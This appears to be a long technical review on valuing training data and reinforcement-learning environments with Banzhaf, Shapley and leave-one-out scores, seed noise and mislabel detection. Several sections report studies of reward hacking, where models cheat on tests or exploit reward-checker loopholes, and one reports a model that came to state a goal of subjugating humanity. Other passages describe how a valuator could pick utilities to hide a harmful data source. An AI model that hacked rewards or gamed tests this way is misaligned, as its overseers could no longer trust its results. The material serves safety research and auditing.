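A stable ranking is not necessarily useful, since sorting the images by file name would also give the same order every time. To test whether values identify bad data, Wang and Jia flipped 10 per cent of the labels in 13 datasets and flagged the 10 per cent of points with the lowest values. Because they flagged as many points as they had mislabelled, the F1 score is roughly the share of mislabelled points they found, and flagging points at random would score about 0.10.

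| Dataset | Banzhaf | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 features | 0.22 | 0.152 | 0.086 |
| Pol | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.097 |
| Wind | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.073 |
| Fraud | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.157 |

Banzhaf values beat Shapley values on eight datasets, lost on four and tied on one. On CIFAR-10, where a pretrained network had turned the images into numerical features, Banzhaf values did best but missed 78 per cent of the mislabelled images.

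The estimation method may also explain part of this pattern. The budget was 100,000 coalitions per semivalue. The three image datasets had 2,000 points each, so Shapley got only 50 random orders on each dataset, and it lost to Banzhaf on all three. Its four wins came on smaller datasets, where the same budget covers more orders.

Banzhaf did better when Wang and Jia used the values as weights, so that training drew high-valued points more often. It had the highest accuracy, or tied for the highest, on 11 of the 13 datasets. Its gains over Shapley were often small. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy was 0.642 with Banzhaf weights, 0.635 with Shapley weights and 0.609 with equal weights.

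Li and Yu made a larger comparison on 20 datasets, most with 1,000 training points, after flipping a fifth of the labels. They used 400,000 training runs for most sets of values, produced ten independent rankings for each value, and averaged the agreement over all 45 pairs. They then checked how well each value found the flipped labels. These are six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Most consistent $w$ | Agreement at that $w$ | Banzhaf agreement | Shapley agreement | Best $w$ for finding wrong labels |
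|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 0.00 | 0.997 | 0.948 | 0.122 | 0.05 |
| Gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.197 | 0.05 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.256 | 0.05 |
| Phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.325 | 0.05 |

Banzhaf rankings were more consistent than Shapley rankings on all 20 datasets, although the Shapley values again came from permutation sampling. The ordinary Banzhaf value, which uses an inclusion probability of 1/2, was the most consistent weighted Banzhaf value only on the Letter dataset. The probability that gave the most consistent rankings was below 1/2 on 16 datasets and above 1/2 on three.

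The near-perfect agreement of 0.997 on Bioresponse at $w=0$ doesn't show that these values are a good guide to a point's effect in a full training set. At $w=0$, a point's value is the score of a model trained on that point alone, minus the score of an untrained model. A single point has no order to shuffle, so the seed can change only the model's starting weights, which probably explains the high agreement.

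The most consistent $w$ was not the best at finding wrong labels on any of the 20 datasets. The best $w$ for finding them was 0.05 on 13 datasets, which fits Kwon and Zou's finding that mislabelled points stand out most in small coalitions. A less stable value can also detect wrong labels better. On 2dplanes, Beta(16,1) rankings were about half as consistent as Banzhaf rankings (0.424 against 0.839), but Beta(16,1) had an F1 score of 0.572, compared with 0.346 for Banzhaf.

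Stability still matters, because enough noise makes any detector useless. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Shapley rankings barely agreed with one another, and their F1 score for detection was 0.229, barely above the 0.20 expected from guessing. Banzhaf values scored 0.625.

A dishonest valuator who wanted to protect a supplier of mislabelled data could use these results to justify choosing $w$ for its consistency. They could publish the agreement between runs as evidence while producing a ranking that is worse at exposing the supplier.

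### A replication without training noise

Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, repeated a study of class-wise Shapley values, which separate a point's effect on its own class from its effect on other classes. They added the Banzhaf value to the comparison. Their main tests used nine datasets, most with 500 training points. The model was a deterministic logistic regression, so the rankings could vary only with the sampled coalitions.

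They first removed the highest-valued points and measured the drop in accuracy. Banzhaf values did better on this test than the class-wise method on eight of the nine datasets, and they needed about a hundredth as many training runs as the other semivalues. The exception was Covertype, whose seven classes differ greatly in size. When they retrained a neural network instead of logistic regression, the same Banzhaf values again did better on eight datasets.

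Banzhaf was much less successful at finding corrupted labels. Semmler and de Benito Delgado suggest that small coalitions contain too few of these labels and that each one has too little effect in large coalitions. They are cautious about this explanation because the rankings were unstable. In 20 runs, no points were consistently among the highest valued under Shapley or Beta(16,1). Banzhaf was generally more stable, but stability was poor overall. Since the model was deterministic, the instability had to come from sampling too few coalitions. They estimate that guaranteeing an error below 0.01 could take up to a hundred times as many samples.

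Leave-one-out rankings, by contrast, were almost perfectly stable, because leave-one-out samples no coalitions and training was deterministic. In the CIFAR-10 test, where training was random, the agreement between its rankings had been 0.001. A value's stability therefore depends on which source of randomness a test includes. Semmler and de Benito Delgado call stable rankings "necessary but not sufficient" for good results.

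A Banzhaf ranking may be worse at exposing corrupted data than its success at finding valuable points suggests. Computing values with a substitute model that needs less compute could also help someone hide corrupted data, because a source that appears harmless in the substitute may still harm the model that people will use. When the replication applied values from logistic regression to gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, every valuation method failed on five of the nine datasets.

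### Why a wrong label can have a value near zero

In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026), Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues removed both seed noise and sampling error. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the majority label among the $k$ most similar training examples. Its training is not random, and they found a fast way to compute its Banzhaf values exactly. They flipped 5 per cent of the labels in 12 datasets and looked for the mislabelled examples among those with the lowest values.

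The exact Shapley values had a higher F1 score than the exact Banzhaf values on eight datasets and the same score on four. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation over five repeats, but the Banzhaf values never scored higher in this comparison, where there was no noise and their robustness to it could not help.

The choice of utility made a bigger difference. A "hard" utility measures whether the majority vote is right, while a "soft" utility measures the share of votes for the right label.

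| Dataset | Banzhaf, hard | Shapley, hard | Shapley, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Fraud | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Pol | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that a mislabelled point surrounded by correct ones rarely changes the majority vote. Suppose $k$ is 5, the mislabelled point is the closest one to a test case, and 5 per cent of the other points nearby also have wrong labels. When the point joins a coalition, it replaces the fifth-nearest neighbour. This makes a correct prediction wrong only if the other four votes are split evenly and the replaced neighbour had the right label. That happens about 1.3 per cent of the time, so the average loss under the hard utility is 0.013. Under the soft utility, replacing a correctly labelled neighbour always loses one vote in five, so the average loss is 0.19.

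A method that finds more wrong labels does not necessarily find more harmful ones, though. When Zhang and colleagues flipped the labels of the lowest-valued points chosen by the soft utility, accuracy often stayed the same at first. The points chosen by the hard utility included fewer planted errors, but flipping their labels improved accuracy significantly.

A harmful source can therefore go undetected if it seldom changes what the utility measures, because its value will be close to zero, which places it in the middle of the ranking instead of at the bottom. For example, overall accuracy would be a poor utility for finding a hidden trigger that affects only a few inputs. In the poisoning tests described earlier, Lin and colleagues measured the model's score for the attacker's chosen label, which is why a handful of poisoned images could stand out.

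Suppliers can also influence the scores by adding useless data. In a small two-dimensional example, Zhang and colleagues added points with random labels far from the test cases. The new points had Banzhaf values of zero and left the other Banzhaf values unchanged. But they received positive Shapley values, mostly from extreme coalition sizes, and the total Shapley value of the original points fell by more than a quarter. If Shapley values determine payment, suppliers who add such points take money from honest suppliers.

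### Rankings under different utilities

The choice of utility can reorder the data even when no one is trying to mislead. In Tamine and colleagues' comparison of accuracy with the F1 score, described earlier, the difference was most extreme on the Credit dataset, where the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 for Banzhaf and −0.47 for Shapley. Shapley values therefore ranked most pairs of points in opposite orders under the two measures. On the Breast dataset, the choice hardly mattered for either value (0.97 and 0.95).

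They also developed a way to check many utilities at once. Suppose a developer scores every trained model on two utilities, such as a language model's helpfulness and harmlessness. Because semivalues are linear, the values under each utility determine the values under any weighted mix of the two.

Each player is a point on a plane, with its two values as coordinates. Each choice of weights for the mix is a direction, and the players are ranked by how far along that direction their points lie. If all the points lie on one line through the origin, changing the weights can only keep the order, reverse it or make all the points tie. If the points are scattered, a small change in the weights may swap the order of many pairs.

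Tamine and colleagues measure robustness as the average angle of rotation before a given number of pairs swap order, divided by the largest possible average. Banzhaf scored highest on almost every dataset because its points lay close to a single line. It also scored highest in every test that mixed two performance measures for regression or multiclass classification.

This check requires no further training once both sets of values have been computed. An auditor can try every mixture of the two utilities and see whether a suspicious source ranks well only under a particular choice of weights. The check can't detect harm that neither utility measures, even if the ranking is stable.

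### Choosing the utility in bad faith

Diehl and Wilson consider a valuator who wants a particular result. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, they point out that many utilities are equally defensible for the same model, and that a dishonest valuator can search among them for the one that most favours a chosen group. They studied three such choices:

- **Very small coalitions.** A model may be impossible to train properly on a few points, so the valuator must decide how to score it. One option is to treat every coalition below some size as untrained.
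- **The scale of the score.** Mean squared error and its square root always agree on which of two models is better, but they give data different values.
- **The cost of errors.** The valuator must decide how many correct detections one false alarm cancels out. Diehl and Wilson varied this number from 1 to 1.5.

The search needs little extra computation. A valuator who has recorded the average marginal contributions at each coalition size can calculate the effect of every cut-off for small coalitions. The group's total value is a linear function of the cost of a false alarm, so the cost that gives the group the highest value is always at one end of the permitted range.

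On a credit dataset, changing the cut-off for small coalitions could raise the median person's Shapley-based payment by about five times the average payment, and some people's by fifteen times. Banzhaf rankings stayed steady when the cut-off changed, but they moved about as much as Shapley rankings when Diehl and Wilson changed the scale of the score or the cost of errors. Across all the datasets and choices, 2 to 5 per cent of the points were ones whose survival under a filter that removed the lowest tenth depended on the utility.

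The four-environment example shows how a change of scale can hide a source. Environments A and B have equal Banzhaf values when the utility is the rate of bad behaviour. Taking the square root of the rate, or squaring it, never changes which of two models behaves worse, but it breaks the tie in opposite directions:

| Utility | Banzhaf value of A | Banzhaf value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.100 | 0.100 |
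| Square root of rate | 0.286 | 0.128 |
| Square of rate | 0.020 | 0.050 |

Someone protecting B would report the square root, and someone protecting A would report the square. The tie makes this example especially easy to manipulate, but the same trick can work on any two players with similar values.

Leave-one-out ranks B first under all three utilities. Its ranking depends only on the order of the scores of the $n$ models that each lack one player, and increasing transformations preserve that order. It is still sensitive to how errors are penalized, and a supplier can defeat it by submitting data twice. Shapley and Banzhaf values are less vulnerable to duplication. When Zhang and colleagues duplicated every point in their two-dimensional example, most of the values that had been nonzero remained so.

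Diehl and Wilson suggest limiting the valuator's freedom through agreed procedures for choosing the utility, records of how it was computed, or standards for each field. An honest auditor can also use the same search to find the utility that makes a source look worst, and then ask whether that utility is reasonable.

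## How large the randomness of reinforcement learning is beside the effect of one environment

The classifiers in the previous section learned from fixed datasets, so a seed could change only how a model learned from its data. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data, so chance affects that too. Repeated training runs of the same language model often end within a point or two of each other in average benchmark score, and removing one domain from the training mix can change the average by about as much. Rates of unwanted behaviour can vary far more, because the model may learn the behaviour in some runs and not in others.

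### Where chance enters a run

Small game-playing agents start from random weights, but a language model normally starts reinforcement learning from an existing checkpoint, which all the runs in a study can share. In *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on models that locate items on a computer screen, three runs started from byte-identical weights. The seed controlled which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order, and the sampling of rollouts.

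Comparing runs that start from the same checkpoint does not show the randomness of the training that produced it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three supervised fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds. Scores varied more between these runs than with any change of data or method in the study.

Task order can also have a large effect. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming tasks with a loophole that let the model write its own tests. They recorded the *onset* of reward hacking, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole. In four task orders chosen with the help of a simulator, the onset came 96.6 per cent later on average than in four baseline orders. A coalition of environments therefore has no single utility until the developer fixes a rule for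 ordering the tasks, such as shuffling them.

The sampled rollouts then become the training data. Most of the language-model studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts of the same task. A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely. In one condition of *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a coin flip sets each reward. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1, so training favours the first and third rollouts whether or not their answers are correct. With a genuine reward checker, the rewards aren't random, but the rollouts it scores are still sampled at random.

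Environments can add randomness, such as a new map for every episode. Hardware can too, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. *AgriManager* (2026) reports that when one trained model was run on two machines with different drivers, 6 of 128 simulated farming episodes came out differently. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem, in which the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the pass rate that training approached from 0.52 to 0.61.

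Making the hardware and software deterministic doesn't remove the variation between seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), which uses a deterministic robot simulator, the learning curves from five runs with the same seed coincided, while those from five runs with different seeds spread widely.

The final evaluation adds noise even when the weights are fixed. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points, so the higher figures may be the whole range of scores. The same model's score on AIME 2024 also differed by up to 8 per cent between computer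 clusters. Many published gains from reinforcement learning were no larger than the variation in the starting model's score.

### How early luck feeds back into the data

Suppose one rollout in 1,000 exploits a flaw in a reward checker. Deng and colleagues' standard setup uses 16 rollouts for each of 16 tasks in every training step, so the exploit has a 23 per cent chance of appearing in the first step. If the rate stays the same, the exploit has a 92 per cent chance of appearing within ten steps.

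The exploit can have a strong effect once it appears. If one rollout uses it and earns a reward of 1 while the other 15 rollouts of the task earn nothing, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$, and each of the others gets −0.26. The exploit becomes more common, so later batches contain more examples of it to reward. In another run, the model may learn to solve the tasks properly before it finds the exploit. Most rollouts then earn the reward, so the exploit gets little advantage.

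Supervised training on a fixed dataset has no such loop. A bad example is in the data in every run, and the seed only determines when the model trains on it. What the model learns from that example can't add more copies of it to the dataset.

Deng and colleagues measured how much runs of the same setup can differ. They ran each of eight setups ten times and repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. Predicting one group's median onset from the other's gave an average error of 23.5 per cent. When they ranked the eight setups by onset, the rankings from the two groups had a correlation of only 0.67. They also found that more rollouts per task can make the onset earlier. In the example, increasing the rollouts per task from 16 to 64 would raise the chance of finding the exploit in the first step from 23 to 64 per cent.

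Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared how much scores vary between runs in supervised and reinforcement learning. In their supervised tests, the middle 90 per cent of runs spanned at most 5 per cent of the possible range of scores. The spreads were much wider when they trained agents on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task for each of two algorithms. On a task that required swinging a pendulum upright, about 30 per cent of one algorithm's runs failed.

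### Measured differences between runs

The problem predates the reinforcement learning of language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2017) found that seeds, software and training settings could change results substantially. When Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times and averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two averages looked like results from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) points out that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

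*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended reporting intervals around average scores when researchers can do only a few runs. Tanaka and Mahmood caution that such intervals describe only uncertainty about the average. The intervals shrink as researchers add runs, but the spread between runs does not.

Several groups have since repeated a language model's reinforcement learning with three seeds. Khatri and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using about 16,000 GPU-hours per run. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also trained on mathematics, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) on programming, and *MLToolBench* (2026) on building machine-learning systems.

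| Study | Score | Variation between three runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | fitted final pass rate | ±2 |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | average of six tests | standard deviation 0.4 |
| *On the Token Value Inequality*, 0.6-billion-parameter model | average of four tests | standard deviation 0.9 |
| *On the Token Value Inequality*, 4-billion-parameter model | average of four tests | standard deviation 0.2 |
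| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7-billion-parameter model | programming pass rate | standard deviation 0.7–1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32-billion-parameter model | programming pass rate | standard deviation up to 0.5 |
| *MLToolBench* | success rate | standard deviation 1.0 |
| *WinDOM* | three separate tests | range 0.4–0.9 |

These figures are reassuringly small, but three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the runs follow a normal distribution, a measured value of 1.0 is compatible with a true value anywhere between 0.5 and 6.3.

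Verma (2026) reports in *What Broke & Why* that a single seed can't establish a 2-point gain in accuracy, because the variation between seeds is larger. After rechecking earlier claims with this in mind, Verma retracted one, based on a single seed, that a compressed number format didn't reduce quality. Verma also found that a loss of accuracy from full fine-tuning was clearer than first thought.

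The noise can also change which of two training methods scores higher. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), ordinary GRPO had a higher first-attempt success rate than a modified version with two of three seeds, but a lower one with the third. When the models had 256 attempts at each problem, the modified version led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

### How much of the noise comes from evaluation

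The benefit of more test rollouts depends on how much the trained models themselves differ. Suppose a behaviour occurs at rate $p$, and a developer tests each trained model on $m$ independent rollouts. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rate between runs, the measured rate has variance of about

$$\sigma^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}.$$

With $p=0.2$, the total standard deviation is:

| Between-run deviation $\sigma$ | 200 test rollouts | 2,000 test rollouts |
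|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.0805 |

At $\sigma=0.08$, ten times as many test rollouts make almost no difference. At $\sigma=0.01$, they cut the total by more than half.

A between-run deviation of 0.08 is realistic for small agents. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents with and without memory to find a ball in a grid world, using 30 seeds for each kind. With the training seeds, the maps and the evaluation separated, evaluation accounted for 16 per cent of the variance in the scores of the agents with memory. The measured standard deviation was 8.7 points, so real differences between the trained agents had a standard deviation of about 8.0 points. Detecting a 5-point gap between the two kinds of agent would take 43 pairs of runs with one evaluation per agent, and still 36 pairs with three.

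The split of the variance depends on the measure. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning its success rate passed a threshold at two consecutive checks. Evaluation noise accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in this yes-or-no verdict. Replaying the saved agents with new random numbers changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory, because many scores lay close to the threshold. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 93 pairs of runs using the verdict and 11 using the success rate.

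Differences between runs were also larger than evaluation noise in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026), a study of agents for the survival game Craftax. The standard deviation across three runs was 0.57, while the standard error of each run's score was about 0.19, so evaluation noise accounted for roughly a ninth of the variance.

On short mathematics tests, by contrast, evaluation noise may explain much of the variation. In *On the Token Value Inequality*, the standard deviation of the four-billion-parameter model's score was 0.2 points for the average but 5.1 points for AIME. Randomness in the models' answers to 30 questions could produce a deviation that large even if the three trained models were equally good.

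More rollouts on the same test tasks also can't show how a model will behave on other tasks. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that 21 pairs of runs would measure the gap between the two kinds of agent to within 5 points on the 64 test maps. Reaching the same precision for maps in general would take 178 pairs, and adding maps would help more than adding runs. A developer who cares about a behaviour in ordinary use faces the same limit if the test covers only a few situations.

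### Effects of removing or adding a domain

The largest differences appear when each source of tasks is tested alone. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on 10,000 examples from each of 95 sources. Scores on a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software faults, ranged from 0 to 32 per cent. Repeated evaluations gave standard errors below 2 points. These don't include seed noise, but all the seed noise in the table above is well below 32 points. However, the training was supervised, and each run used only one source, so the comparison is between coalitions of a single player.

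Removing a domain from a mix has a smaller effect. *SCOPE* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on four kinds of open-ended tasks, along with four variants that each left out one kind. Leaving out writing, planning or summarisation lowered the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 points. The paper doesn't report the spread between seeds, so the noise has to be estimated from other studies. If an average score has a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.0 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.4 points. The drops are therefore about one to three standard deviations, which is suggestive but not decisive.

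The full mix's lead over the best variant grew from 0.24 to 0.99 to 1.55 points over three rounds of training. This steady growth may not reflect a real advantage, because each round continues from the one before, so an early lead that arose by chance could also persist and grow.

Scores on individual benchmarks can change much more than the average. Without writing tasks, the *SCOPE* model lost 8.1 points on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), adding general tasks to a mix of reasoning tasks raised the Arena-Hard score from 71.5 to 84.8, but the score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose only from 86.8 to 87.8.

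Two runs of one setup with different seeds in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) give a rough idea of the noise in such comparisons. They differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except the science test GPQA, where they differed by 4.0. The Arena-Hard changes of 8.1 and 13.3 points are therefore probably real, but a 1-point change on MATH-500 could easily be noise. All these experiments added or removed whole domains, so removing one of dozens of environments should usually have a smaller effect on the average score.

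Stopping early to save compute can make the comparison misleading. After one pass through the training data, four setups in *Where and What to Reward?* scored 7.3, 20.1, 27.4 and 73.2 on a programming test. These early scores mostly reflected how quickly each model had learned the answer format. From the fifth pass onwards, the setups' programming scores were similar.

### Effects of changing the reward

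Changing a reward can matter as much as removing a domain. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for a model that answers questions with a search tool, using three seeds for each. The reward that gave credit only for exact answers did worst with all three seeds. The order of the other two, which gave partial credit, depended on the seed. Average scores ranged from 0.271 to 0.307. The consistent last place is limited evidence, because even if the three rewards were equally good, there would be a one in nine chance of the same reward coming last with all three seeds.

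In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the reward checker used either all the available tests or a restricted set. The larger model's pass rate was almost the same with all the tests (61.6 per cent) as with the most restricted set (61.7 per cent). But the choice of tests changed whether failing programs tended to give wrong answers or exceed resource limits, and these differences were well above the seed noise. A value based on the pass rate would not reflect this change.

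Rewards can improve scores even when they carry no information about the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Both gains are far larger than the standard deviations between runs on the MATH test in *On the Token Value Inequality*, which were 1.0 to 1.7 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, and random rewards again helped this model but did little for a Llama model or made it worse.

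The training algorithm may have produced the gain by amplifying a useful habit the model already had, such as reasoning in code. Alternatively, the model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model.

Whichever explanation is right, an environment with an uninformative reward isn't necessarily a dummy player. Random rewards appear to add 21.4 points over no reinforcement learning, and correct rewards added only 7.7 points more. These figures come from one starting model, and the same environments could rank differently with another.

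### Reward hacking that spreads

The effects most relevant to safety can be much larger. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks with training on tasks that deliberately rewarded hacking. It used two models, one that had previously learned a character based on assigned rules and one that had learned rules grounded in values. The researchers tested both on programming tasks with conflicting tests, which a model can pass only by cheating.

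*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models first on examples and then by reinforcement learning on number puzzles with a loophole that allowed cheating. It then tested the models for similar cheating on HumanEval, a separate programming test.

The published rates don't include the spread between seeds, so the last column of the table assumes a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, as in the variance example. The difference between two trained models then has a standard deviation of 0.113. The difference between a trained model and the starting model has a standard deviation of 0.08, because the starting model doesn't vary.

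| Comparison | Hacking rate | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks → hackable tasks, assigned rules | 0.5% → 52% | 4.6 |
| Ordinary tasks → hackable tasks, value-grounded rules | 6.4% → 13% | 0.6 |
| Puzzles with a loophole, Qwen2.5-7B, before all training → after | 3% → 38% | 4.4 |
| Puzzles with a loophole, Qwen3-8B, before reinforcement learning → after | 3% → 17% | 1.8 |

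The same kind of training had a clear effect on one model and an uncertain effect on another. Single runs can therefore identify an environment that makes a rare behaviour common, but not one that raises the behaviour's rate by a few percentage points.

Adding an environment can also reduce hacking on one test but not on another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* compares mixing the hackable tasks with ordinary chat and mixing them with training on a written set of principles. With the principles, the two models hacked in 26 and 24 per cent of cases on one test, compared with 37 per cent for both with chat. On the tasks with conflicting tests, the models trained with the principles hacked at least as often as those trained with chat.

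### Equal noise is unlikely, but may not matter

Wang and Jia's robustness argument carries over to random noise if the noise is equally large in every coalition. *DISCOVER* (2026), on reinforcement learning with images and text, contradicts this assumption. It compared its method of selecting training data with random selection, using three seeds. With 10 per cent of the data, its method scored higher in all three runs, by an average of 3.25 points. With 5 per cent, scores varied more between seeds, with standard deviations of 2.3 points for its method and 1.4 for random selection, and random selection scored higher in one of the comparisons. The seed probably also changed which data the model received, so not all of this variation comes from randomness in training.

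For a behaviour that either takes hold or doesn't, unequal noise is almost unavoidable. Suppose it takes hold in a fraction $\pi$ of the runs on a coalition, with a rate of $h$ in those runs and zero in the others. The average rate is $\pi h$, and the variance between runs is

$$h^2\pi(1-\pi).$$

The variance is small when the behaviour almost never or almost always takes hold, and largest when it takes hold half the time. Kronecker noise can't reproduce this pattern because its variance can't rise and then fall as the coalition grows.

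The noise is then largest in mid-sized coalitions, where the Banzhaf value often puts most of its weight, but the signal may be largest there too. Suppose each environment adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the behaviour takes hold. Replacing one environment with a slightly riskier one then changes $\pi$ by an amount proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. The noise variance is also proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, so the ratio of signal to noise variance is the same for every coalition. By the earlier rule that weights should be proportional to this ratio, the best weights are equal, as they are in the Banzhaf value. This argument supports the Banzhaf value for a reason that Wang and Jia's theorem doesn't cover, but it fails if a behaviour needs a particular combination of environments.

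### Shared errors between runs

The assumption that errors are independent between coalitions is more plausible for errors caused by the seed. Reveron-Fonseca trained both kinds of agent with the same 30 seeds. The difference between agents that shared a seed had a standard deviation of about 12 points, the same as for unrelated runs. Once two agents behave differently, the same random numbers lead them to different experiences. The two agents also had different networks, so language models that start from the same checkpoint might stay more alike.

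Other errors can affect many runs together, such as a chance feature of the checkpoint that every coalition starts from. If the feature has the same effect on every coalition, the effect cancels when the developer compares two of them. But if the checkpoint happens to be prone to one environment's exploit, it will raise that environment's value in every run. More reinforcement learning seeds will make the ranking more consistent but won't correct this error. Verma also found that one result wouldn't reproduce because a software library had changed. If a developer trains some coalitions before such an update and others after it, the change can look like the effect of an environment.

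### Runs that split into two groups

Outcomes also often don't cluster around an average. Only about 32 per cent of the results that Tanaka and Mahmood tested were compatible with a bell curve. Some were lopsided, and others formed two separate groups. Rates of reward hacking may form two groups even if onset times vary smoothly, because a developer who stops every run at the same step will stop some before reward hacking begins and others after.

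For example, suppose a behaviour takes hold in 10 per cent of runs without environment B and in 40 per cent with it, and occurs at a rate of 0.8 when it does. B raises the average rate from 0.08 to 0.32, a true effect of 0.24. A comparison of one run with B and one without it will give one of three results:

| Measured effect of B | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 36% |
| −0.8 | 6% |

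No single comparison gives a result close to the true effect, and more than half show no effect. The formulas for the variance of a value still hold, since they don't depend on a bell curve. But the chances of a wrong order calculated from bell curves in earlier sections, such as one in 430, do not apply to small studies of such behaviour.

Small studies may also fail to detect the variation. If a behaviour develops in 30 per cent of runs, there is about a one in three chance that it will develop in none of three runs. The developer would then measure a rate near zero with hardly any noise, and could wrongly conclude that one run per coalition is enough to rule the behaviour out.

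## Effects that need several environments, or that any of several can cause

More training runs reduce noise, but they don't help much if the chosen value gives little credit to the environments responsible for a behaviour. This can happen when the behaviour needs a combination of environments, or when any one of several can produce it. An inclusion probability that suits one case is a poor choice for the other, which is an argument for the Banzhaf value that doesn't rely on the safety margin.

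### How each value divides the credit

Suppose $k$ environments are involved in an effect of size 1. In a *joint effect*, all $k$ must be present, so an environment makes a difference only if the other $k-1$ have joined. In a *redundant effect*, any one is enough, so an environment makes a difference only if none of the others has joined. Each environment then has the following value:

| Value | Joint effect | Redundant effect |
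|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $1$ | $0$ |
| Shapley | $1/k$ | $1/k$ |
| Banzhaf | $2^{-(k-1)}$ | $2^{-(k-1)}$ |
| Weighted Banzhaf | $w^{k-1}$ | $(1-w)^{k-1}$ |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values don't distinguish effects that need several environments from effects that any of several can cause. Leave-one-out does, but it gives an environment that can cause an effect of the second kind the same value as one that does nothing.

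### Published examples

The clearest example of a joint effect comes from supervised training. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional character with two traits, then fine-tuned them to show only one of the traits. One character was interested in quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. After fine-tuning only on the interest in quantum mechanics, the model began to produce statements that its goal was to subjugate humanity.

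The documents and the fine-tuning together produced the second trait in 23 to 93 per cent of answers, across three characters and two models, but neither produced it alone. The error bars include only the variation from sampling answers, but random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain a rise from zero in all six cases.

The links between traits could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character, who had one of the first character's traits and one new trait. Fine-tuning on the first character's other trait then brought out the new trait in 64 to 100 per cent of answers. No document described those two traits together, so a developer who inspected the documents one at a time would not find the cause.

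Reinforcement learning can also produce joint effects. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on every combination of mathematics, puzzles and programming. The programming scores were as follows, with the last one worked out from their published averages:

| Training domains | Programming score |
|---|---|
| none | 67.5 |
| mathematics | 64.2 |
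| puzzles | 71.4 |
| programming | 74.0 |
| mathematics, puzzles | 44.9 |
| mathematics, programming | 75.1 |
| puzzles, programming | 74.9 |
| all three | 73.6 |

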